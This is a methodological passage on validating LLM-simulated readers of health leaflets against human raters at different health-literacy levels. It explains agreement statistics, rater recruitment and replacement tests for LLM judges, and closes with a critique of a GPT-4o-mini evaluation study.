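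### How readers at different levels differ

People with lower health literacy tend to understand less of what they read. In *Social Determinants of Health and Informed Consent Comprehension*, a study of parents whose children were joining cancer trials, parents with limited health literacy scored 65 on average for understanding the trial's purpose and procedures, compared with 76 for those with adequate health literacy. On risks and benefits, the averages were 63 and 73.

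*Effects of additional context information in prescription drug information sheets on comprehension* reports that people with higher health literacy were more likely to call a drug information sheet clear and easy to understand, and were more confident that they had understood it. The format of the sheet had no significant effect on any of these ratings. A reader's literacy may therefore raise or lower their ratings of all texts, and a simulated reader would need to reproduce that shift as well as the ranking of the texts.

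Gaps in how well people understand a consent form can't be reliably inferred from gaps in how well informed they feel. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (2026), average comprehension was 66%, 79% or 69%, depending on which of three forms people had read, but between 93% and 96% of each group felt well informed. A simulated reader trained to match that feeling could barely distinguish the best form from the worst. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a 2026 study in Romania, found a moderate correlation between how well people thought they understood a consent form and how well they actually understood it, so self-ratings are somewhat informative but can't replace a test.

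The gap between levels also depends on the text. *The Comprehension, Cosmetics, Convenience, Content, and Credibility of Infographic Patient Information Leaflets* (2025) compared existing medicine leaflets with versions redesigned around pictures. The redesign apparently removed much of the disadvantage of having low health literacy. The correlation between health literacy and comprehension was 0.39 for the existing leaflets and 0.13 for the redesigned ones, and the latter was not statistically significant.

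*Know Your Audience* (2024) found a similar pattern in ratings of plain-language summaries of research, though it grouped readers by familiarity with the topic, not by health literacy. In one of its experiments, the least familiar readers rated the simplest summaries much easier to read than the most complex ones, a difference of 1.65. The difference was 0.66 for the next group and close to zero for the two most familiar groups. Readers who know a subject well may therefore be unable to judge which version would suit a beginner.

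In the Turin studies, the 341 members of the public understood the letters better if their self-reported health literacy was sufficient rather than inadequate. The size of the difference is uncertain because the published figures exactly match those in the row for self-rated health and are probably a misprint. Among the 791 students, self-reported health literacy made no difference. They were all in healthcare training, so a low score on the questionnaire may have reflected modesty more than poor reading. Bert and colleagues report perceived clarity for each letter but not for each literacy level, the comparison most needed to check simulated readers.

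Researchers can't use a text to show that a simulation captures the difference between literacy groups if the human groups rate that text almost the same. Suppose people with low health literacy give an easy leaflet an average of 4.4 and people with high health literacy give it 4.5. A model that ignores the persona and always answers 4 or 5 will match both groups almost perfectly. The set of texts therefore needs some dense ones on which the groups clearly disagree, and some easy ones to check that the model doesn't invent a disagreement. It's safest to pick the dense texts using a pilot group and then collect the final ratings from other people, because a gap that looked large in a small pilot will often shrink.

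### How many raters and how many texts

A hundred ratings from two people are much less useful than a hundred from twenty. Some people rate every text more generously or more strictly than others do, and collecting more ratings from the same person does not cancel out that bias.

Suppose that raters at one literacy level differ in general strictness with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and that individual ratings vary by a further 0.8 points for other reasons. If *r* is the number of raters and *n* the total number of ratings, the typical error in the group's overall average is √(0.6²/*r* + 0.8²/*n*). Two raters with 50 texts each give an error of 0.43 points. Twenty raters with five texts each give an error of 0.16, for the same total of 100 ratings. (The standard deviations are invented, but a researcher can estimate the real ones from a pilot.)

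Comparing the model with people text by text takes more ratings, because each text needs its own reliable average. If 20 people at each level all rate the same 30 texts, the typical error for one text at one level is √((0.6² + 0.8²)/20), or 0.22 points. The error in the difference between two levels is about 0.32, so a half-point gap on a single leaflet could still be due to chance. At two minutes a text, each person would spend an hour rating, which is probably close to the limit for someone who finds reading tiring.

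The number of texts also matters. Each Turin study used a single discharge letter in two versions. That gives a good estimate of how people respond to one letter about lung disease, but hardly any evidence about letters on heart failure or diabetes. A simulated reader that matched the people in both studies might have done so only because of the topic.

### Who is missing from the panel

If 6% of volunteers had low health literacy, as in the Danish sample, a researcher would have to screen more than 330 people to find 20 who did. If low health literacy meant the lowest category of the Newest Vital Sign and the volunteers resembled the Hungarian sample, the number would be more than 1,100.

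Online recruitment makes it harder to find raters at each literacy level. Karácsony and colleagues advertised in online communities and on social media, and warn that this may have skewed their sample by education, income and interest in pregnancy information. In the public Turin study, about a quarter of the people who started did not complete the comprehension questions. The published data don't show who they were, but people who found the letter difficult had the most reason to give up. An online panel also excludes anyone who cannot manage an online form, which is a serious loss for a study of low health literacy. When panel members take a performance test at home, researchers cannot tell whether they asked a chatbot for the answers.

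Rasmussen and colleagues approached people in the waiting rooms of two Danish general practices and offered them a questionnaire on paper or online. Only 24 of 326 people declined, and about a fifth of those who took part chose paper. But the sample contained few people with low scores, perhaps because everyone in a waiting room has already managed to make an appointment. Adult literacy classes and community centres would reach some of the people clinics miss.

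Staff can read the screening questions aloud to someone who struggles with print, but they shouldn't read out the leaflet, because a rating from someone who heard it does not show how clear the printed version is. If some people cannot read the leaflet at all, the researcher should record that as a result and keep them in the study.

### What to tell the raters

The human raters and the model should get the same texts, questions, scale and possible answers. Otherwise, a difference in their ratings may come from a difference in wording.

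Human raters should not, however, be given the description of the reader. The model needs it because it has no health literacy of its own, but people should answer as themselves. A rater told to imagine being someone who struggles with appointment slips would be simulating a reader, as the model does, and may be insulted if the description is accurate. The rubric should also be the same at every literacy level, to avoid the problem that Song and colleagues created by using separate rubrics.

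People with the lowest health literacy must be able to read that rubric, and researchers are poor judges of whether they can. Rasmussen and colleagues asked 25 patients to think aloud as they filled in the questionnaire. Some thought a statement about the "surrounding environment" was about nature, as intended, while others thought it was about whether their friends drank or smoked. A few similar interviews would show whether raters take "clear" to mean easy to follow, well printed or honest.

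Raters also remember what they have just read. A leaflet seems easier after a dense consent form than after a comic strip, and the third leaflet on the same vaccine is easier than the first because the reader has learned something. The model normally avoids these effects because each text is given in a new conversation. Researchers can reduce their influence on human ratings by giving each person the texts in a different random order, so that no leaflet always benefits from following a harder one.

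## Computing agreement and reading the numbers

Each text has two scores, one from the simulated reader and the other from a person or the median of several people at the same literacy level. Many statistics can reduce these pairs to a single number, and they can give very different impressions of the same data.

Three invented sets of scores show how widely the statistics can differ. In each set, a model and a person rate 100 leaflets for clarity from 1 to 5, and the person gives 10 leaflets a 3, 70 a 4 and 20 a 5. In Sets A and B, the model uses each score exactly as often as the person does, but the two raters' scores are unrelated in Set A and usually match in Set B. In Set C, the model scores every leaflet one point below the person.

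| Model's score | Person gives 3 | Person gives 4 | Person gives 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A: 1, B: 7 | A: 7, B: 3 | A: 2, B: 0 |
| 4 | A: 7, B: 3 | A: 49, B: 61 | A: 14, B: 6 |
| 5 | A: 2, B: 0 | A: 14, B: 6 | A: 4, B: 14 |

*Number of leaflets with each pair of scores in Sets A and B.*

### Agreement and chance

Raw agreement is the share of texts that both raters give the same score. It is 54% in Set A (1 + 49 + 4 leaflets), 82% in Set B and zero in Set C.

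Tolerant match also counts near misses, usually scores one point apart. It is 96% in Set A and 100% in the other two sets. The Set A figure is high even though the two raters' scores are unrelated, because every score is a 3, 4 or 5 and only a 3 paired with a 5 counts as a miss. A model that gave every leaflet a 4, regardless of its content, would do even better, with 70% raw agreement and a tolerant match of 100%.

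Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this kind of luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected from two unrelated raters who use each score as often as these two do. In Sets A and B, both raters give a 3 to 10% of leaflets, so unrelated raters would both give a 3 to the same leaflet 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. They would both give a 4 49% of the time and a 5 4% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.01 + 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.54. Raw agreement in Set A is also 0.54, so its kappa is 0. In Set B, kappa is (0.82 − 0.54) ÷ 0.46 = 0.61, so the raters achieve 61% of the possible improvement on chance. In Set C, *p*ₑ is 0.21 and kappa is −0.27, which is negative because the raters agree less often than unrelated raters would.

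Kappa treats a one-point gap as just as bad as a four-point gap. Weighted kappa gives larger gaps a larger penalty:

κ_w = 1 − (average penalty observed ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

The penalty is the size of the gap with linear weights and the square of the gap with quadratic weights. Set B has 18 leaflets with a one-point gap, so the average penalty is 0.18 either way. By chance, 42% of leaflets would have a one-point gap and 4% a two-point gap, for an expected penalty of 0.50 (linear) or 0.58 (quadratic). Weighted kappa is therefore 0.64 (linear) or 0.69 (quadratic).

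The choice of weights matters much more in Set C, where linear weighted kappa is 0.04 and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.37. Readers can't interpret a "weighted kappa" unless the paper names the weights, and a researcher who chooses the weights after seeing the results can pick whichever gives the higher value.

### What correlation leaves out

Correlation measures whether the model's scores rise and fall with the person's. If *m* is the model's score for a text, *h* is the person's, and *m̄* and *h̄* are their averages over all texts, Pearson's correlation is

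*r* = Σ(*m* − *m̄*)(*h* − *h̄*) ÷ √[Σ(*m* − *m̄*)² × Σ(*h* − *h̄*)²]

Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, and texts with equal scores share the average of their ranks. Kendall's correlation compares texts two at a time. The version that allows for ties takes the number of pairs that the model and the person put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and then divides the result by √(*u*ₘ × *u*ₕ), where *u*ₘ and *u*ₕ are the numbers of pairs to which the model and the person give different scores. Set B contains 4,950 pairs of leaflets. The two raters put 1,583 pairs in the same order and 45 in opposite orders, and each gives different scores to 2,300 pairs, so Kendall's correlation is 1,538 ÷ 2,300, or 0.67.

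| Statistic | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 54% | 82% | 0% |
| Tolerant match (one point) | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.61 | −0.27 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Pearson correlation | 0 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | 0 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Kendall correlation | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |

In Set C, all three correlations are perfect although the model never matches the person's score. The model is as good as the person at choosing the clearer of two drafts, but it is a poor choice for discarding every text that scores below 3, because it would throw out the 10 leaflets that the person considers just good enough.

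Pearson's correlation and quadratic weighted kappa are closely related, and comparing them reveals this kind of error. Quadratic weighted kappa equals

2 × covariance ÷ [variance of *m* + variance of *h* + (*m̄* − *h̄*)²]

When both raters have the same average and spread, as in Set B, kappa equals Pearson's correlation. If kappa is much lower than the correlation, the model is too harsh or too generous, or it spreads its scores too widely or too narrowly. The average difference between the model's scores and the person's shows whether the model is harsh or generous overall. This difference is −1 in Set C and 0 in the other two sets.

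Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond correlation* that rank correlations are also harder to interpret on short scales, because 100 texts rated from 1 to 5 must contain many ties. They add that people who rate texts on such a scale are not trying to rank them against each other.

### When nearly every text gets the same score

Suppose two raters each give a 4 to 90 leaflets and a 5 to the other 10, with no relation between their choices. They agree on 82% of leaflets (0.9² + 0.1²), the same as the raters in Set B, but their kappa is 0 rather than Set B's 0.61. High agreement can come with a very low kappa when one score dominates, which is known as the kappa paradox.

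Real data can also show high agreement with a kappa near zero. In one part of the data that Elangovan and colleagues analysed, people compared answers from two chatbots and were unanimous on 26 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 3 agreed with them on 92% of these, but Fleiss's kappa, which is similar to Cohen's but allows any number of raters, was −0.04. People preferred the same chatbot in 24 of the 26 cases, and the model chose it every time.

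Both numbers are right. The model would seldom be wrong about comparisons like these, but nothing in the results shows that it can recognise an exception. For a simulated reader, the exceptions may be the unclear leaflets that the hospital most wants to find. The best remedy is to include more of them in the test, because no formula can make up for having too few.

Some researchers use a different formula instead. The statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1 keeps the structure of kappa but calculates chance agreement as

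*p*ₑ = Σπ(1 − π) ÷ (*q* − 1)

where π is the average share of ratings that the two raters give to each score and *q* is the number of scores on the scale. With the 90 fours and 10 fives, *p*ₑ falls to 0.045 and AC1 is 0.81. That seems reasonable if the raters agree because most of the leaflets really are alike. But AC1 also gives Set A a respectable 0.48, although the model's scores there say nothing about which leaflets the person finds clear. Since simulated readers may well give almost every text the same score, AC1 could hide the very fault that the researcher needs to find.

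Krippendorff's alpha is useful when there are more than two raters, or when some raters skip texts:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ ÷ *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same text, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings from the whole pool. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. With squared differences, alpha is 0.69 in Set B, like quadratic weighted kappa, but only 0.08 in Set C, where kappa is 0.37. Kappa estimates chance disagreement from each rater's own distribution of ratings, while alpha estimates it from the pooled ratings, so the model's harshness counts as disagreement in alpha.

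This can lead to conflicting conclusions about a real model. Elangovan and colleagues compared people's ratings of the relevance of summaries with those of an LLM judge called G-Eval. Spearman's correlation was 0.53, which many researchers would call moderate, but alpha was 0.25.

Their more basic objection is that alpha assumes the raters are interchangeable, which a person and a language model are not. People's errors are partly random and tend to change when they rate again, whereas a model may make the same error every time. Agreement statistics were not designed to detect such repeated errors, but the table of paired scores often shows them immediately. In another comparison, the LLM judge gave no summary a 1 and hardly any a 5, although people's median rating was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries.

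### What "substantial" means

Researchers often translate kappa into words. The usual labels come from a 1977 paper by the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1 | Almost perfect |

Song and colleagues describe kappas above 0.60 as substantial agreement. Landis and Koch acknowledged that their boundaries were arbitrary. In a 2012 guide for medical researchers, Mary McHugh calls kappas from 0.60 to 0.79 only moderate.

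Even if everyone used the same labels, the same label could describe very different performance, because kappa depends on how the scores are spread. A model's agreement might be "substantial" on a varied set of leaflets and "slight" on a uniform one, with no change in how the model rates them. The labels also don't account for how serious a mistake would be. A kappa of 0.61 may be high enough for choosing which of ten drafts to show patients first but far too low for approving insulin instructions.

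### Allowing for the number of texts

The 100 leaflets are a sample, and another sample would give somewhat different results. For a correlation, the usual 95% confidence interval comes from a method by the statistician Ronald Fisher. It converts *r* to a scale on which the sampling error is roughly the same size whatever the correlation, adds the margin there, and converts back:

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)]

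Limits on this scale: *z* ± 1.96 ÷ √(*n* − 3)

Each limit converts back to a correlation as (e^(2*z*) − 1) ÷ (e^(2*z*) + 1).

For Set B, *r* is 0.69 and *n* is 100, so *z* is 0.848 and the margin is 0.199. The limits of 0.649 and 1.047 convert back to correlations of 0.57 and 0.78. With 50 leaflets, the interval would run from 0.51 to 0.81, and with 30, from 0.44 to 0.84.

The approximate margin for kappa is 1.96 × √[*p*ₒ(1 − *p*ₒ) ÷ *n*] ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ). In Set B this gives an interval from 0.45 to 0.77, so even with 100 leaflets we cannot tell whether the agreement is "moderate" or "substantial".

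Fisher's method assumes scores that roughly follow a bell curve, which five-point ratings do only loosely. The bootstrap avoids that assumption and works for any of these statistics. The researcher draws 100 leaflets at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, recalculates the statistic, and does this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. This interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of leaflets, but if only two people rated them, the researcher still doesn't know whether another two would have agreed with the model.

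### Comparing the spread of answers

So far each text has had one human score, but twenty people with low health literacy will not all give a leaflet the same rating. Suppose 30% give it a 2, 40% a 3 and 30% a 4, while a model returns a 3 every time. Ma and colleagues used three measures that apply to such data.

The distance between the most common answers is zero here, since both are 3. This measure is easy to understand, but it ignores everyone who did not choose the most common answer. It can also jump when one or two people change their answers.

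Expected distance is the average gap between a randomly chosen answer from the model and a randomly chosen answer from the people. In this case, where the model always answers 3, it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.60. A second model that matched the distribution of human answers exactly, with 30% twos, 40% threes and 30% fours, would have a worse expected distance of 0.84, because it sometimes answers 2 when the randomly chosen person answers 4. Expected distance therefore favors a model that stays in the middle, and a low value does not show that the model has captured how people vary.

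Jensen-Shannon divergence does reward the second model. If *P* is the distribution of human answers, *Q* the distribution of the model's answers and *M* the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σ*P* log₂(*P* ÷ *M*) + ½ Σ*Q* log₂(*Q* ÷ *M*)

where each sum covers all the possible answers. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. It is 0 for the second model and about 0.40 for the first. Its weakness is that it ignores the order of the answers. If everyone gives a leaflet a 2, a model that always answers 3 and a model that always answers 5 both get a divergence of 1, although the first is much closer.

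All of this needs enough human ratings of each text to form a distribution. When each text has only about three, Elangovan and colleagues suggest grouping the texts by their median human rating, calculating the divergence within each group, and averaging the results, weighted by group size. They acknowledge that this can hide a serious mismatch on a single text.

### How close people come to each other

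To judge a model's result, the researcher has to know how much the people's answers differ from one another. A perfect imitation of the group above would get an expected distance of 0.84, but the same distance would be bad for a group whose members all give the same answer.

The split-half baseline estimates how much people in the same group ordinarily disagree. Ma and colleagues randomly divided each group of people into two halves, calculated the same statistic between the halves as between the model and people, and repeated this 200 times. If the model is much further from the people than the halves are from each other, ordinary disagreement is unlikely to explain the difference. On questions about how clear or difficult a text was, the halves had an expected distance of 0.93 within a single education group. Most of that distance presumably reflects variation between individuals rather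 than a difference between the halves as groups.

For correlations, the baseline can be used to estimate the best result any model could achieve. Suppose that 20 people rate every leaflet and that the average ratings from two random halves correlate at 0.60. Averages from all 20 people contain less noise than averages from ten, and the Spearman-Brown formula estimates their reliability as 2 × 0.60 ÷ (1 + 0.60), or 0.75. Because these averages still contain some noise, a model that predicted exactly how clear such readers find each leaflet on average would correlate with them at only about √0.75, or 0.87. A model that reached 0.80 would therefore be close to the limit.

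The model's repeatability also limits how closely its ratings can agree with people's. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) examines how inconsistent LLM judges are with themselves. A researcher can check a model's consistency by running the prompt twice and calculating the agreement between the two sets of scores.

### Recent tests of LLM judges

The same arithmetic can make a model appear to agree with people better than people agree with each other. Elangovan and colleagues found an example in a task where five people judged whether one sentence followed from another. The people's agreement with one another, measured by alpha, was 0.70, while the model's agreement with the majority was 0.72. On the items that divided people most, the people's figure was 0.04 and the model's was 0.37. On the items where all five agreed, the model's figure was 0.83, below the people's 1.00. The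 researchers recommend reporting results separately for texts with high and low human agreement.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, argue that such comparisons are still unfair. Combining several people's ratings removes some of their individual noise, so a model compared with the combined rating has a steadier target than a person compared with one other person. To correct for this, they leave out each human rater in turn and compare that person's ratings with the median of the rest.

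He and colleagues applied this to ratings of computer code and of the notes in which programmers describe their changes. One rating was of how well a note explained the reason for a change. On the notes that raters disputed most, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.63, while the people's agreement with one another was 0.40. When the researchers instead compared each person with the median of the others, the human figure rose to 0.57, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

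Sorting texts by disagreement also biases the comparison between models and people. When texts are selected because the human raters disagreed about them, those raters are certain to score poorly on agreement. He et al. demonstrated this on summaries of code by putting a person in the model's place and letting two other raters determine which summaries were disputed. The person appeared to beat the human baseline by 0.48 for one programming language and 0.39 for another, while GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same test was 0.26 and 0.30. An ordinary rater cannot agree with people much better than people agree with each other, so the person's lead must come from the selection. Selecting unanimous texts creates the opposite bias, because it guarantees the human raters a perfect score.

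Across all the texts, the best judge from each original study scored below the left-out person in all nine comparisons, although the gap was small or uncertain in two. Three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) did not consistently do better.

He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, which is 0 for a scorer who guesses at random and 1 for a typical human rater. For each text, let *C* be the average distance between the people's ratings, *D* the average distance from the model to the people, and *R* the average distance from the random scorer to the people. The text's weight *w* is *R* − *C*, or zero if that is negative, and the score is

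Σ*w*(*R* − *D*) ÷ Σ*w*(*R* − *C*)

In their example, three people rate one text 5, 5 and 5 and another 4, 4 and 3. The model rates both 4. If the random scorer uses all five scores equally often, *R*, *C* and *D* are 2, 0 and 1 for the first text and 1.33, 0.67 and 0.33 for the second. The score is 2.67 ÷ 4.44, or 0.60. A text that people rate 1, 3 and 5 gets no weight. This is reasonable for testing whether the model's ratings match those people agree on, but it discards the texts that show whether a simulated group varies as a real one does.

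Other researchers have designed tests that give a yes-or-no answer on whether a model can replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) observe in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that nobody has established how high an agreement score must be to justify this. Their test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 texts. For each person, it measures the share of texts on which the model is at least as close to the other raters as that person is, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the model. The test lowers the person's share slightly because models are cheaper, and the model beats that person if its own share is still significantly higher. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with at least one prompt.

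*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for studies where different people rate different texts. The test draws three human ratings of each text, replaces one with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this on resampled sets of texts. The model passes if the replacement increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10% in at least 95% of the repetitions. Across 20 datasets, the 18 models passed in 35% of the combinations tested with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each. About 100 texts were often sufficient for the test.

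The allowance is too large when people hardly agree. If their alpha is 0.05, disagreement is 0.95 and the test allows alpha to fall by 0.095, which would take it below zero. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

A model can also pass with a mixed panel while misrepresenting some of its members. On ratings of whether chatbot conversations were safe, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters. Only one passed in all 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. A researcher should therefore test a simulated reader with low health literacy against people with low health literacy alone, which requires at least three of them to rate each text. Omar and colleagues also offer a stricter version of the test, which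 fails a model that makes the panel's ratings much more consistent as well as one that makes them less consistent. This version suits studies where the spread of opinion matters.

All these methods assume that each rating records what the rater thinks. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, question this. Someone who finds a leaflet clear except for one paragraph may consider a 3 and a 4 equally fair, but has to choose one. If people tend to choose 3 and the model tends to choose 4, they seem to disagree even though both would accept either score. Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same problem when it is computed from these forced choices.

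Guerdan and colleagues compared eight models on 11 rating tasks and found that counting every answer a rater would find reasonable, instead of forcing each rater to choose one, sometimes changed which model looked best. For judging whether online comments were toxic, Claude Sonnet 3.5 came first and Mistral Small seventh when raters had to choose one answer. When all reasonable answers counted, Mistral Small came first and Claude Sonnet 3.5 performed 30% worse. Raters of leaflets could also mark every score they consider fair, but this makes the task harder and needs a trial with people who have low health literacy.

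### Choosing a statistic

| Question | Statistic | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| How often do the model and the person give the same score? | Raw agreement | Agreement by chance |
| How often is the model badly wrong? | Tolerant match, alongside the result for a model that always gives the most common score | Consistent one-point errors |
| Does the model recognise which texts get which score? | Cohen's kappa, or weighted kappa if larger errors matter more | Good performance on texts that nearly all deserve the same score |
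| Does the model put texts in the same order as people? | Spearman or Kendall correlation | A constant shift |
| Is the model too harsh or too generous? | Average difference | Errors that cancel out |
| How well do several raters agree, if some skip texts? | Krippendorff's alpha | Errors that all the raters share |
| Do the model's answers vary as people's do? | Jensen-Shannon divergence | The order of the scale |
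| Does the model give the typical answer? | Distance between the most common answers | Everyone who answers differently |
| How much of the gap is ordinary human disagreement? | Split-half baseline | Bias shared by the whole group |
| Could the model replace one rater? | The tests by Calderon and colleagues or Omar and colleagues, run at each literacy level | Errors that the model shares with people |

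## Worked example: rating corrections of health misinformation

Song and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's ratings of health misinformation corrections with ratings from six people, two at each level of health literacy. They concluded that the model was a reliable evaluator and that its behaviour "adapts well to different user profiles". It is reasonable to conclude that the model is reliable for texts like the ones they tested, but the evidence that it adapts well to different users is weak.

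### The people and the texts

The researchers randomly selected 50 false health claims, each with three corrections, one each for readers of low, medium and high health literacy. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest of the three models they tested as writers, had written the corrections from instructions alone. The instructions were to use everyday words, short sentences and simple analogies for low-literacy readers, and precise language and research-backed arguments for high-literacy readers.

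Three women and three men rated the corrections. They lived in the United States, were aged 15 to 35, and ranged in education from high school to graduate study. None had worked on the project before. They followed the same guidelines as the model and scored the corrections from 1 to 5. Each spent about two hours on the task.

This design has several strengths. Song and colleagues screened people with a health literacy questionnaire, where many researchers would have used their own colleagues as raters, and compared each simulated reader with people at the matching level. They also reported how well the two people at each level agreed with each other, which gives a baseline for judging the model's figures.

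Two people cannot represent everyone with low health literacy. The panel also had no one over 35, although limited health literacy is more common among older people.

### What the agreement figures mean

| Literacy level | Tolerant match, model and people | Tolerant match, two people | Kappa, model and people | Kappa, two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Medium | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
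| High | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

*Agreement on how clear and effective the corrections were, from Song and colleagues.*

All six tolerant match rates are multiples of 0.02, as they would be if each came from 50 pairs of scores. If so, the model's score fell outside the tolerance for three corrections at the low level and two at each of the other levels.

Song and colleagues do not state how far apart two ratings could be and still count as a match. A tolerance of one point seems likely, because they chose the measure to allow for how hard it is to agree exactly on a five-point scale. But they also report a "tolerant match" above 0.80 for a separate check of factual accuracy, which used only the labels 0 and 1. A one-point tolerance would count every pair of those labels as a match, so the term presumably had another meaning there.

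If the tolerance was one point, a rate of 0.94 may be easy to reach, because a program that gave every correction a 3 would miss only the 1s and 5s. To tell how much better the model did than this, we would need to know how often people used each score, which Song and colleagues did not publish. The experts consulted for *COSMIN Risk of Bias tool to assess the quality of studies*, a checklist for research on health measurements, recommended reporting these frequencies alongside kappa, partly because kappa depends on how varied the sample is.

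The weights used for kappa are also missing. The appendix describes a weighted kappa that penalises larger gaps more heavily, so the weights could be linear or quadratic. For the same pairs of scores, quadratic weighted kappa cannot exceed Pearson's correlation when that correlation is positive, and *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) shows that the two are equal where kappa reaches its maximum. At the high level, kappa is 0.65 and Pearson's correlation is 0.61, so either the weights were not quadratic or the two statistics were calculated from different pairs of scores.

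Each correction had two human scores, and the researchers do not explain how they combined them. They could have compared the model with each person, with the average, or with a score the two people agreed on. The choice matters most at the high level, where the model appears to agree with people slightly better than they agree with each other. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, compared models with the average of two experts and warned against concluding from such a result that the model rates better than people, since an average contains less noise than one person's ratings.

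The differences in kappa are too small to interpret. If the scores were spread roughly as in Set B in the previous section, a kappa of 0.65 from 50 texts would have a margin of error of about ±0.23. The model's shortfall of 0.10 at the low level and its lead of 0.02 at the high level are both smaller than that. With so much uncertainty, the identical kappas do not show that the model works equally well for all three groups.

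Even so, the model's scores were clearly related to people's scores. The lower limits of the confidence intervals for Pearson's correlation are all around 0.4 or higher, so the relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini could probably help separate this small model's better corrections from its worse ones.

### Whether the model adapts to each level

The claim that the model adapts to different readers rests on three correlations at each level.

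| Literacy level | Pearson (95% interval) | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.68 (0.50–0.81) | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Medium | 0.67 (0.48–0.80) | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| High | 0.61 (0.40–0.76) | 0.73 | 0.70 |

*Correlations are from Song and colleagues. The intervals use Fisher's method and assume 50 independent texts per level.*

Pearson's correlation is highest at the low and medium levels, so Song and colleagues infer that the model comes closest to people's actual scores there. The two rank correlations are highest at the high level, and they infer from this that the model is especially good at ranking texts for sophisticated readers.

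The first inference does not follow from the statistic, because a constant difference between the model's scores and people's does not affect Pearson's correlation, as in Set C. The average difference was needed to answer the question, but the researchers do not report it.

Both inferences also depend on differences that could easily be due to chance. The intervals for Pearson's correlation overlap almost completely, and a gap as large as the one between 0.68 and 0.61 would appear more than half the time even if the true correlations were equal. For Spearman's correlation, the largest gap is between 0.60 and 0.73, and one that size would appear about a quarter of the time. (These calculations treat the levels as independent. They are only roughly so, because the corrections answer the same 50 claims.)

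At the high literacy level, a couple of unusual texts could explain why Pearson's correlation is lower than the other statistics. If the model and people gave nearly the same scores to 48 corrections but differed by three points on the other two, those two could lower Pearson's correlation a lot, because it squares distances from the average. They would have less effect on rank correlations and on kappa with linear weights. The tolerant match of 0.96 fits this explanation, since it leaves two of the 50 corrections outside the tolerance.

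Larger samples would make the correlations more precise but would not show that the model adapts to the literacy level it is given, because Song and colleagues compared each of the three simulated readers only with people at the same level. GPT-4o-mini might have matched the low-literacy raters just as well with the high-literacy description, or with no description at all.

### When nearly every correction gets a 4

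After this check, Song and colleagues used the simulated readers to compare three ways of writing corrections: instructions alone, instructions plus retrieved evidence, and their own system, which adds training. They report the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 but don't say how they converted them. The natural conversion is to subtract 1 from each rating and divide by 4, which turns ratings of 1 to 5 into 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

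With Llama-3.1-8B as the writer, their system's high-level corrections average 0.75 with a spread of 0.00. If the conversion is right, every one of them got a 4. If the ratings were divided by 5 instead, 0.75 would mean an average rating of 3.75, but identical whole-number ratings can't average 3.75.

The other ratings for this writer are almost as uniform. The low-level corrections written from instructions alone have an average of 0.75 and a spread of 0.03. If the researchers tested the 88 claims they had held out from training, a single rating of 3 or 5 among 87 fours would produce those figures. (Their table calls the spread a variance, but one entry combines an average of 0.36 with a spread of 0.25. No scores between 0 and 1 with that average can have a variance above 0.23, so the figures are presumably standard deviations.)

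This is score compression, and it occurs throughout the study. The researchers tested 81 combinations of three methods, three writers, three literacy levels and three sets of claims. No combination has an average above 0.75, so GPT-4o-mini can hardly ever have given a 5 without also giving a lower score that offset it. In eight combinations, the average is 0.75 with no spread.

GPT-4o-mini can give lower scores. Corrections that the small model wrote from instructions alone average between 0.58 and 0.68, with spreads between 0.14 and 0.22. The uniform ratings could therefore mean that the larger model's corrections are about equally good. But two misinformation experts read 50 of the trained system's high-level corrections, from the group that received only 4s, and found some too dense. They also criticised repetitive openings and a detached tone. Because every correction in this group got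 the same rating, the ratings cannot help a writer find the dense ones.

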